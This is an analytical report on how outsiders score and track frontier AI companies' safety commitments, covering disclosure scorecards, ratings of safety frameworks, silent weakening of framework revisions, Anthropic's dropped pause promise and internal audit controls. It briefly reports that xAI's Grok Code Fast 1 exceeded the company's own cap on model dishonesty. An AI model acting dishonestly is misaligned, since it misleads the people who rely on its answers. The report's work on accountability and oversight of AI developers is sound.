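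Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Palantir doesn't appear to develop frontier models, so its score sheet gives it full marks on weight security by default, but the headline figures count it as a zero. With the default marks, the average rises to 23% and only ten companies have zero. Leaving Palantir out gives an average of 18%, and seems fairer because the company may have no such weights to protect. Weight security is still the companies' worst category in all three versions.

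Default marks matter more for watermarking (labelling AI-generated images and sound). The average score there was 92%, the highest for any commitment, but eight companies got all four points because their main models generate neither images nor sound. Half of the 14 points on Palantir's score sheet are defaults.

Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, an easy one to earn because such descriptions also advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

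An average of 52% looks much harsher than Stein-Perlman's verdict. Both can be right, because he accepted programmes that arguably fitted the wording, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted documents that proved it. But they disagree about whether OpenAI's bounty scheme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said it excluded them, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for including them. The source cited in their score sheet dates from 2023, before his criticism, so a later change to the scheme does not obviously explain the disagreement.

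### Rating the promise itself

Some commitments can be checked with hardly any rubric, such as the Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The Midas Project's 2025 tracker of the Seoul commitments followed their progress. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen signatories were missing from its list ten months after the deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai, a signatory then called Zhipu, had no published framework, and it urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

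A company can meet that deadline with a very thin document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore rated the text of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Working at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, they adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

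A company would score well if it stated the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and named measurable signs that a model is approaching that level. It would also say how well its safeguards must work once those signs appear, and commit to pausing if they fell short. Each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion has a score, quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

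Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified important decisions, including whether to pause development.

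Stelling and colleagues accept that measuring a young industry against aviation is bound to produce low scores, so they added a more forgiving yardstick, an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

The shortfall was largest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis the figures were 39% and 17%. The difference makes sense, because a developer can copy the role of chief risk officer from banks, but nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

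### Bringing in conduct

Both of these scorecards rely mainly on companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of sources. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, press reports, the results of outside safety benchmarks, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

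Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so the experts decided what mattered most. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to produce an overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
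| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences because scores between two grades are rounded down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI, which had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, fell 0.02 short of keeping it. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

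Grades for individual domains vary more. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade in any domain. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

The experts could consider some of the companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the domain on current harms, they had benchmark results from outside groups such as Stanford's and records of how companies had responded to serious incidents. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

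The institute made a similar comparison to reach its finding that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It found that reassuring public messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. The finding names three of the nine companies and is based on a qualitative reading of their behaviour, without a count of promises kept and broken. A company can lobby against a safety bill and still run every test in its own framework. Still, the comparison gives outsiders good reason not to treat a chief executive's speeches as evidence of what happens inside the company.

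### How a high score can sit beside a broken promise

Wang and colleagues measured companies' disclosure, Stelling and colleagues measured the content of their commitments, and the Future of Life Institute combined both with some evidence of conduct. A company can do well on any of these scorecards and still break its commitments.

OpenAI earned the White House point for advancing safety research by developing its Preparedness Framework, since the criterion required only that a company produce research or safety tools. Fortune's report that OpenAI had withheld compute from its superalignment team could not have affected the score, because the researchers excluded leaks and press reports. They wanted each company to control its own result through what it published. This is fair to the companies but leaves out most of the evidence they would prefer to keep quiet.

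The researchers also gave companies credit for good steps even when other practices worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations. The researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation, but they did not deduct the point because they wanted a consistent minimum standard and the commitment was too vague to define a stricter one.

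A simpler problem with rating a framework's text is that a company deserves credit for publishing a measurable limit, but keeps that credit after exceeding it. xAI's cap on dishonesty was precise enough for outsiders to see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it, but a rater who looked only at the wording would have had no reason to change the score.

Even a scorecard based on conduct could hide a serious failure in an average. A company that met 29 of the 30 White House indicators but let any employee copy its model weights would score 97%. The average would give that security failure the same weight as a missing education programme, although only the security failure could let an outsider obtain a dangerous model. Someone who wants to know whether a company can be trusted with a particular danger should look up the relevant indicator and ignore the total.

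OpenAI led the AI Safety Index's risk assessment domain, helped by a broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, in the same year that critics accused it of skipping safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The ranking does not conflict with the accusation, because the domain covers how well a company looks for danger and the dispute was about what OpenAI did after finding some. The critics even relied on test results that OpenAI had published.

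### Secrecy, weights and the graders' views

Companies can fairly complain that these methods count secrecy as failure. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could meet the other seven in private. Secrecy can also be sensible, because publishing details of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them.

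Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises in public, and that each indicator on weight security had been met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. This is a good argument for publishing more. Anthropic revealed little by disclosing that it had an insider-risk programme, and others could do the same. But the 17% figure still doesn't measure how well companies protect their weights, because a company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero.

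The Future of Life Institute did not grade companies' investment in weight security because they so rarely disclose it. This avoids penalising careful companies that disclose little, but it also protects careless ones. It would be better to record "no evidence" separately from "evidence of failure". Readers can partly make this distinction for the White House study, whose score sheets separate indicators where the researchers found nothing from those where they found something inadequate.

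The weights are also open to criticism. With 30 equal indicators, public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outsiders who find flaws, only because the researchers drew seven indicators from one commitment and two from the other. If the scores are recalculated from their tables so that each of the eight commitments counts equally, OpenAI still leads with 85%, followed by Anthropic with 77%, but Microsoft overtakes Google. The average for all companies falls to 49%. The makeup of the leading group is therefore fairly secure, but the order within it depends on the weights.

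Weights can matter more for headline figures. Stelling and colleagues calculated a score of 54% for their imaginary company, which matches the plain average of its scores in the four areas. Without governance, the average would be 47%. Neither figure is wrong, but the difference matters when 54% is quoted as proof of what is achievable, because governance is the easiest area to copy from other industries.

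The AI Safety Index leaves its weights partly to the experts' judgement, which makes their opinions more important. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI might reasonably disagree.

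Opinions also affect the choice of indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could decline to do either and still keep every safety promise it had made.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection is partly valid for the indicator on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning (further training by a customer), because a company loses control of its weights once it releases them. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework or why it didn't answer the survey. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both ranked higher.

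A grader with strong views can still grade accurately, and the best way to check is to let other people repeat the work. The White House study and the framework ratings both include a justification for every score, so a sceptic can challenge any of them. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI would still have received a C+ if one panellist's grades had been left out.

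Agreement between scorecards is less reassuring when they aren't independent. Anthropic has the highest-rated framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues and the best grade for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index. But the index took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two results are partly the same finding. The White House study is a better cross-check because it used different graders and older evidence. Its score sheets also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three, but all three companies publish a lot about themselves, which raises their scores on each scorecard.

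## Tracking changes to the commitments themselves

A score for a safety framework applies only to the version the researchers read. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty when it released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. Zhu found that xAI dropped the limit from its framework in June 2026, promised instead to judge whether each risk was acceptable, and published no account of the change. If xAI released the same model today, an auditor with only the current framework would find no broken commitment.

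An auditor who reads only the current text of a company's commitments will miss how much successive revisions have weakened them. Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test every new model, then limits the promise to major models, and later writes that it "may" commission such tests. A yearly audit could find full compliance each time, even after the company had stopped using outside testers.

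The Midas Project logs edits like these individually on Watchtower. In September 2026, Zhu tried to measure what share of them readers could learn about from the companies' own accounts of their revisions.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks at least once, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs. Anthropic provided redlines, marked-up copies showing every change to the text, for five of the others.

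Version numbers did not always indicate whether a framework had changed. In March 2025, Meta changed the text of its framework but kept calling it version 1.1. One edit narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it.

For each pair, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier version and looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one, even if the company had moved or reworded it. The company might have retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it to another document. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments. The comparison produced 710 entries, including 173 additions.

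A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. "Must" and "will" were treated as stronger than "intend to", which was treated as stronger than "may". A plain statement such as "we test" counted as a firm commitment. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" was not, unless the rule itself also changed.

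Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good test of these rules. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. In version 3.0, DeepMind wrote only "has been used", so a model that could cause the acceleration no longer reaches the threshold until it has done so. This is a material change. Zhu emphasised a different edit, the loss of the "2x" figure, but DeepMind had introduced that figure with "e.g.", so under Zhu's rules it was arguably an illustration.

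Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers when the company had published an account:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn both. Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
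- **Partially announced:** the reader would learn which commitment, or which group of commitments, had changed, but not how. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, when it had moved from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve.
- **Silent:** the reader would learn neither. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but in the next version it kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

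The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. The strict version treats partial announcements as silent and the lenient version does not. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent, then:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M* = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = *S* / *M* = 118 / 392 = 30%

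The difference between the two rates, 34%, is the share of changes that companies disclosed in part. In these cases a reader knows roughly where to look but has to compare the texts to find out what changed.

The 392 changes come from eight pairs of versions. Zhu calculated no rate for xAI's four pairs because xAI published no account of the changes in any of them. This seems generous to xAI, which disclosed the least. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. But Zhu also left out Anthropic's redlined revisions, and including them would have lowered both rates.

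The rates also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer accounts did not have much lower rates of silent changes. Anthropic used about 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 of its policy, and 67% of the changes were silent on the strict measure. DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in about 350 words and had a rate of 48%, the lowest of the eight. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but the relationship is weak. Microsoft and DeepMind each listed six items, yet Microsoft had the highest rate, at 86%.

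### Which changes stay silent

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened, but the figure is still 70% without these mixed cases.

The three-quarters figure for weakenings leaves out the commitments the companies added. With additions included, weakenings are 48% of all material changes. A count also can't show whether a new promise to publish reports compensates for a lost promise to pause.

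Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This difference favours decoupling over structural secrecy as an explanation, because structural secrecy gives no reason to expect more omissions for one kind of change than the other.

On the lenient measure the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit the subject of a weakening as the subject of a strengthening. But they were more likely to mention the subject of a weakening without saying which way it had moved (37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings). A company that says it has "sharpened" a threshold it weakened tells readers which commitment changed but misleads them about how.

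The evidence for this asymmetry is fairly weak. The asymmetry appears in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those contain very few strengthenings (OpenAI's has two), and Anthropic's first revision shows the opposite pattern. Zhu's significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent. Zhu rejected the same kind of test when comparing forms of changelog, because changes within one revision tend to resemble each other.

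The results also depend heavily on one person's judgement. Zhu designed the codebook, settled the disputed cases and knew the hypothesis, and no other human coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

Two Claude models that had not taken part in the first pass recoded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether the company had announced a change, partially announced it or kept silent. Agreement on this second question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667.

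The strict rate nevertheless held up well. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate is much less reliable, because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries. Most of the drop came from changes that Zhu recoded from silent to partially announced, two categories that the strict rate counts in the same way.

Nobody has measured the same thing for banks or drug companies, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high. A company's silence also does not prove that it meant to hide anything.

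### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision had the most material changes. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It also said the company would pause if a model in training became too capable for the security in place.

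In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead. It must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and it can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

| In version 2.2 | In version 3.0 | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model outgrows the security in place | Delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Announced |
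| Delete model weights in some circumstances | Removed | Announced |
| Reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training scale adjusted for better methods) or six months of further tuning | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Partially announced |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
| Plan independent security audits, including tests by renowned experts | A looser description in a separate compliance document | Silent |

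Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. Anthropic was open about the most important one, so the case against version 3.0 does not depend on concealment.

Anthropic had already weakened the promise. In 2023 it committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In October 2024 it changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. Anyone who compares version 3.0 only with version 2.2 will miss this change.

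The earlier policies also contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it expanded. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. From the second version it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pause was therefore always conditional. But Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

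Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its ASL-3 protections, and promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) said three problems together had made its old policy unworkable. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights against the most capable states, which described this level of security as "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined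 the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

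Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different explanation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and that it mainly corrected design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would be capable enough that the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

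Karnofsky thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He also thought it would not persuade governments, since a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

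He also argued that the threat of a pause had become a poor way to motivate staff. The ASL-3 goal of blocking jailbreaks had worked because it was ambitious but achievable, and it brought together teams that would otherwise have had other priorities. The next level was so far out of reach that people could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope. The consequences of admitting that a model had crossed a threshold also put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

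#### The critics and the replies

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. In the comments under Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the promise.

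Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. He argued that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and said he had never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea. A reply in the same thread conceded that there was probably some truth in the complaint about careers, but asked who had promised what.

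The right to revise a commitment is a weak defence on its own. As one commenter argued, a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that the revision took a long and difficult year, so Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked. The delay does show that the old text slowed the company down, but it came from debate within Anthropic, in which outsiders who had relied on the promise had no say.

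Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise that nobody would follow. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also pointed out that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

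Honesty is a convincing reason to change the text, but it doesn't restore the protection outsiders thought they had. If Anthropic was never likely to pause alone, the old promise gave less protection than many people believed, and the company benefited from their trust in the meantime.

Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, no incident prompted the decision. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would never accept a costly delay once the promise was gone. But the company chose the standard and the length of the delay, and starting training in November would not have broken any commitment.

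### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic now has two policies, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it issued to meet its legal obligations. The framework came out on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law on frontier AI took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises are therefore in the voluntary document rather than the legally binding one.

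Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar criticism in a list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He said Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the alternative contained no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei answered Calvin's list at length, pointing to decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including its support for the California law and its aggressive filtering of biological questions.

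There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework. A company that faces penalties for missing any of its goals has a strong incentive to set easier ones, so a voluntary policy may be the better place for ambitious plans. But an auditor who checked only the compliance framework would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, without learning whether the company had kept the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy.

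The arrangement also makes changes harder to follow. Zhu classed Anthropic's commitments on security audits as relocated because a looser version remains in the compliance framework, although Anthropic did not connect the two in its account of version 3.0. In the compliance framework's own changelog, Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it had revised the risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models", but did not say whether they had become stricter or looser. Readers could not check, because Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier versions from the site that hosted them.

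### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. DeepMind could describe the change to its research threshold in one sentence: "The threshold is weaker because it now applies only after a model has accelerated AI progress, whereas it previously applied once a model could do so."

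California already requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes, but a justification explains why a commitment changed and may not list everything that changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 explained in detail, and often candidly, why the company had dropped its commitment to pause. A reader could finish it without learning that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep a list of other worrying capabilities.

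A redline, by contrast, takes little work to produce and includes every edit, so a company cannot leave out an awkward one. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it has published a redline with every revision since version 3.0, up to version 3.4 in July 2026. For version 3.1, Zhu found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted two of them on the strict measure.

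Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. Six of the fifteen passages marked in the redline for version 3.1 were purely editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes in any of its accounts. Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy a duty to list changes, which seems too generous if the duty includes stating their direction. Redlines are probably least useful for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where most of the page would be marked. Anthropic did not publish one for that revision.

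A list of changes and a redline work best together. The list shows what the company thinks it has changed, and readers can use the redline to look for anything the list omits. A company could still describe a weakening as an improvement, and some changes do strengthen a commitment in one respect while weakening it in another. But critics could test that specific claim, whereas they can't test a claim that the commitments were "sharpened".

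Tracking changes would also benefit companies that want to loosen their commitments for good reasons. Karnofsky asked people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. They can do that only if they know what the company has loosened.

Anthropic keeps something close to this kind of record for its Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the full text of each goal that Anthropic has completed or significantly changed, with the original date and deadline. One entry is for an automated method for finding jailbreaks, a goal Anthropic set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The archived text lets anyone compare the original goal with what Anthropic says it delivered.

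## Internal systems that tie commitments to practice

Outsiders can use a list of changes to see what a company currently promises, but someone inside the company still has to keep those promises. When several teams share the work, that job can easily end up assigned to nobody.

Banks and airlines deal with this problem through internal controls, the routine procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. An AI developer could apply the same methods to its safety commitments.

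### From promise to check

The system begins with a register, a single list of everything the company has publicly committed to. Most entries come from safety frameworks, but others come from system cards, agreements with governments, blog posts and interviews. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk levels shows why the list has to be complete. A register covering both of OpenAI's frameworks would have prompted someone to decide before each launch whether the levels were due.

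Every commitment then gets an owner, a named person with enough authority to make sure the company keeps it. The owner first writes down how the company interprets the wording. OpenAI "recently realized" that its rule on internal safeguards was ambiguous, but not until the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, when the rule was about to matter.

Next, the company links the commitment to a decision point, where work stops until someone approves it. Public release is the obvious one, but commitments about internal use need an earlier one, because staff may use a model for months before its release.

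The owner also specifies which records staff must keep, preferably before anyone knows whether those records will reflect badly on the organisation. Staff must also keep them long enough for someone to check them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample audit finding in which routine deletion had removed the conversation logs before investigators could read them.

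Up to this point the people doing the work are vouching for themselves, so someone else has to check a sample of their decisions against the records. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. A rule that an executive must read the test results before every launch is well designed, but it isn't operating if she signs the form a week after the launch. They suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections, and comparing decisions with the company's numerical limits. The second test would have caught xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1. They also suggest that auditors look for cases where the framework stopped or changed something. If there are none, the company may never have come near danger, or its staff may be ignoring the framework.

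When a check fails, the tester reports it to someone who can order a correction and who is not responsible for meeting the commitment. The company corrects the fault, tests the correction and publishes the outcome, leaving out only details that would create a security risk.

Anthropic already publishes something similar to such a register, a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it does to meet each one. For example, under monitoring after release, it lists its bug bounty programmes and an address for reporting safety problems. Readers can see which activities the company counts towards that commitment, but they would also need test results to judge whether those activities work.

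### One commitment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised to test the release version of every new model for dangerous biological abilities before launch. In the example entry below, the company and events are fictional.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will test the release version of every new model for dangerous biological capabilities before launch." |
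| Source | Safety framework, version 2 |
| Interpretation | The release version is the exact set of weights that customers receive. Any further training creates a new version. |
| Owner | Head of biological risk testing |
| Decision point | Release approval. The product team cannot open access without the owner's dated confirmation. |
| Evidence | Test report, digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights, signed approval |
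| Check | Each quarter, internal auditors compare the fingerprints for every release. |
| Result | **Failed.** The fingerprints matched for three releases and differed for the fourth. |
| Cause | Engineers trained the fourth model for six more days after the test, to stop it refusing harmless requests. The approval form asked whether testing was complete, but not which version the testers had used. |
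| Report | Auditors told the chief executive and the board's risk committee within two working days. |
| Correction | Repeat the tests on the released version within three days. Within thirty days, make the launch software reject any weights that do not match a test report. |
| Retest | Auditors try to launch an untested version in a trial, then check the next three releases. |
| Publication | Correct the model's system card now and describe the failure in the next risk report. |
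| Status | Open until the retest succeeds |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. One of the example checks Gomez and colleagues give is to compare the fingerprints of the tested and deployed versions.

Even if the repeated tests were to show that the released model was harmless, the check would still count as a failure, because the company promised to test the model before launch. Repeating the tests does nothing for the next model, but the change to the launch software does. That change is also a better fix than reminding engineers, who would be just as busy before the next launch.

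Public documents would probably never have revealed this failure. The system card would have described real tests with good results, on a model very close to the one on sale. Critics of Google's Deep Think update were asking about the same kind of difference between the tested model and the released one, and had no way to settle the question.

The auditors in the example could check all four releases. With larger numbers they would need to sample, and a small sample can easily miss violations. If two of twenty decisions broke a commitment and auditors picked five at random, the chance of missing both would be (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%. They would have to check sixteen of the twenty to bring it below 5%. A developer makes few decisions as important as a release, so it may as well check every one and sample only routine events. If 1% of many thousands of access permissions were improper, a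 random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Separating the work from the checking

Many companies divide these jobs according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks, such as the engineers who train a model and the manager who releases it. The second line is specialists who set rules, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors. They check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

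Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers need internal audit as a third line of defence, partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected. He also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last weakness seems especially serious in AI, because judging whether a team tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability takes rare expertise, and many of the people who have it probably work on the tests themselves.

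Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. They would let general auditors read policies and minutes, while a smaller technical group examined weights and test logs in a secure room from which nobody could copy anything. Auditors who see only documents can assess a control's design but have little basis for saying that it works.

Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit would miss roughly three releases before it took place. Checks on governance stay valid for longer, because committees change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues propose that the findings of external audits should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, and the same rule would suit the results in a register.

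### How an internal audit proceeds

Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for auditing an AI product against the principles its developer claims to follow. They illustrate it with two imaginary projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens for child abuse. There are five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The product team states its objectives and principles. Auditors review the intended use and who might suffer from it.
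2. **Mapping.** Auditors record who worked on the system, interview them, and start listing the ways in which it could fail and the consequences of each.
3. **Artifact collection.** Auditors check that all the required documents exist, including those describing the model and its training data. For the smile detector, the data sheet shows that 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** Auditors try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
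5. **Reflection.** Auditors compare the results with the principles, and write a plan with the engineers to deal with the problems.

At the end, the company keeps all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the important decisions. The company might go ahead with the smile detector after training it on more varied faces, but cancel the screening tool because its mistakes could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

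The procedure would need some changes before a developer could use it to check commitments. Raji and colleagues audit against principles as broad as "Justice", whereas a promise to test before launch leaves less to interpret. They also don't address how to choose which systems to audit, and a register would help with that. When documents are missing, they let auditors require the product team to write them afterwards. These documents can help an auditor understand the system, but they are weak evidence that the company kept a promise, and they should show the date they were actually written.

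They recommend checklists that ask staff to describe what they did, because yes-or-no questions encourage people to tick boxes. The approval form in the fictional example failed in this way.

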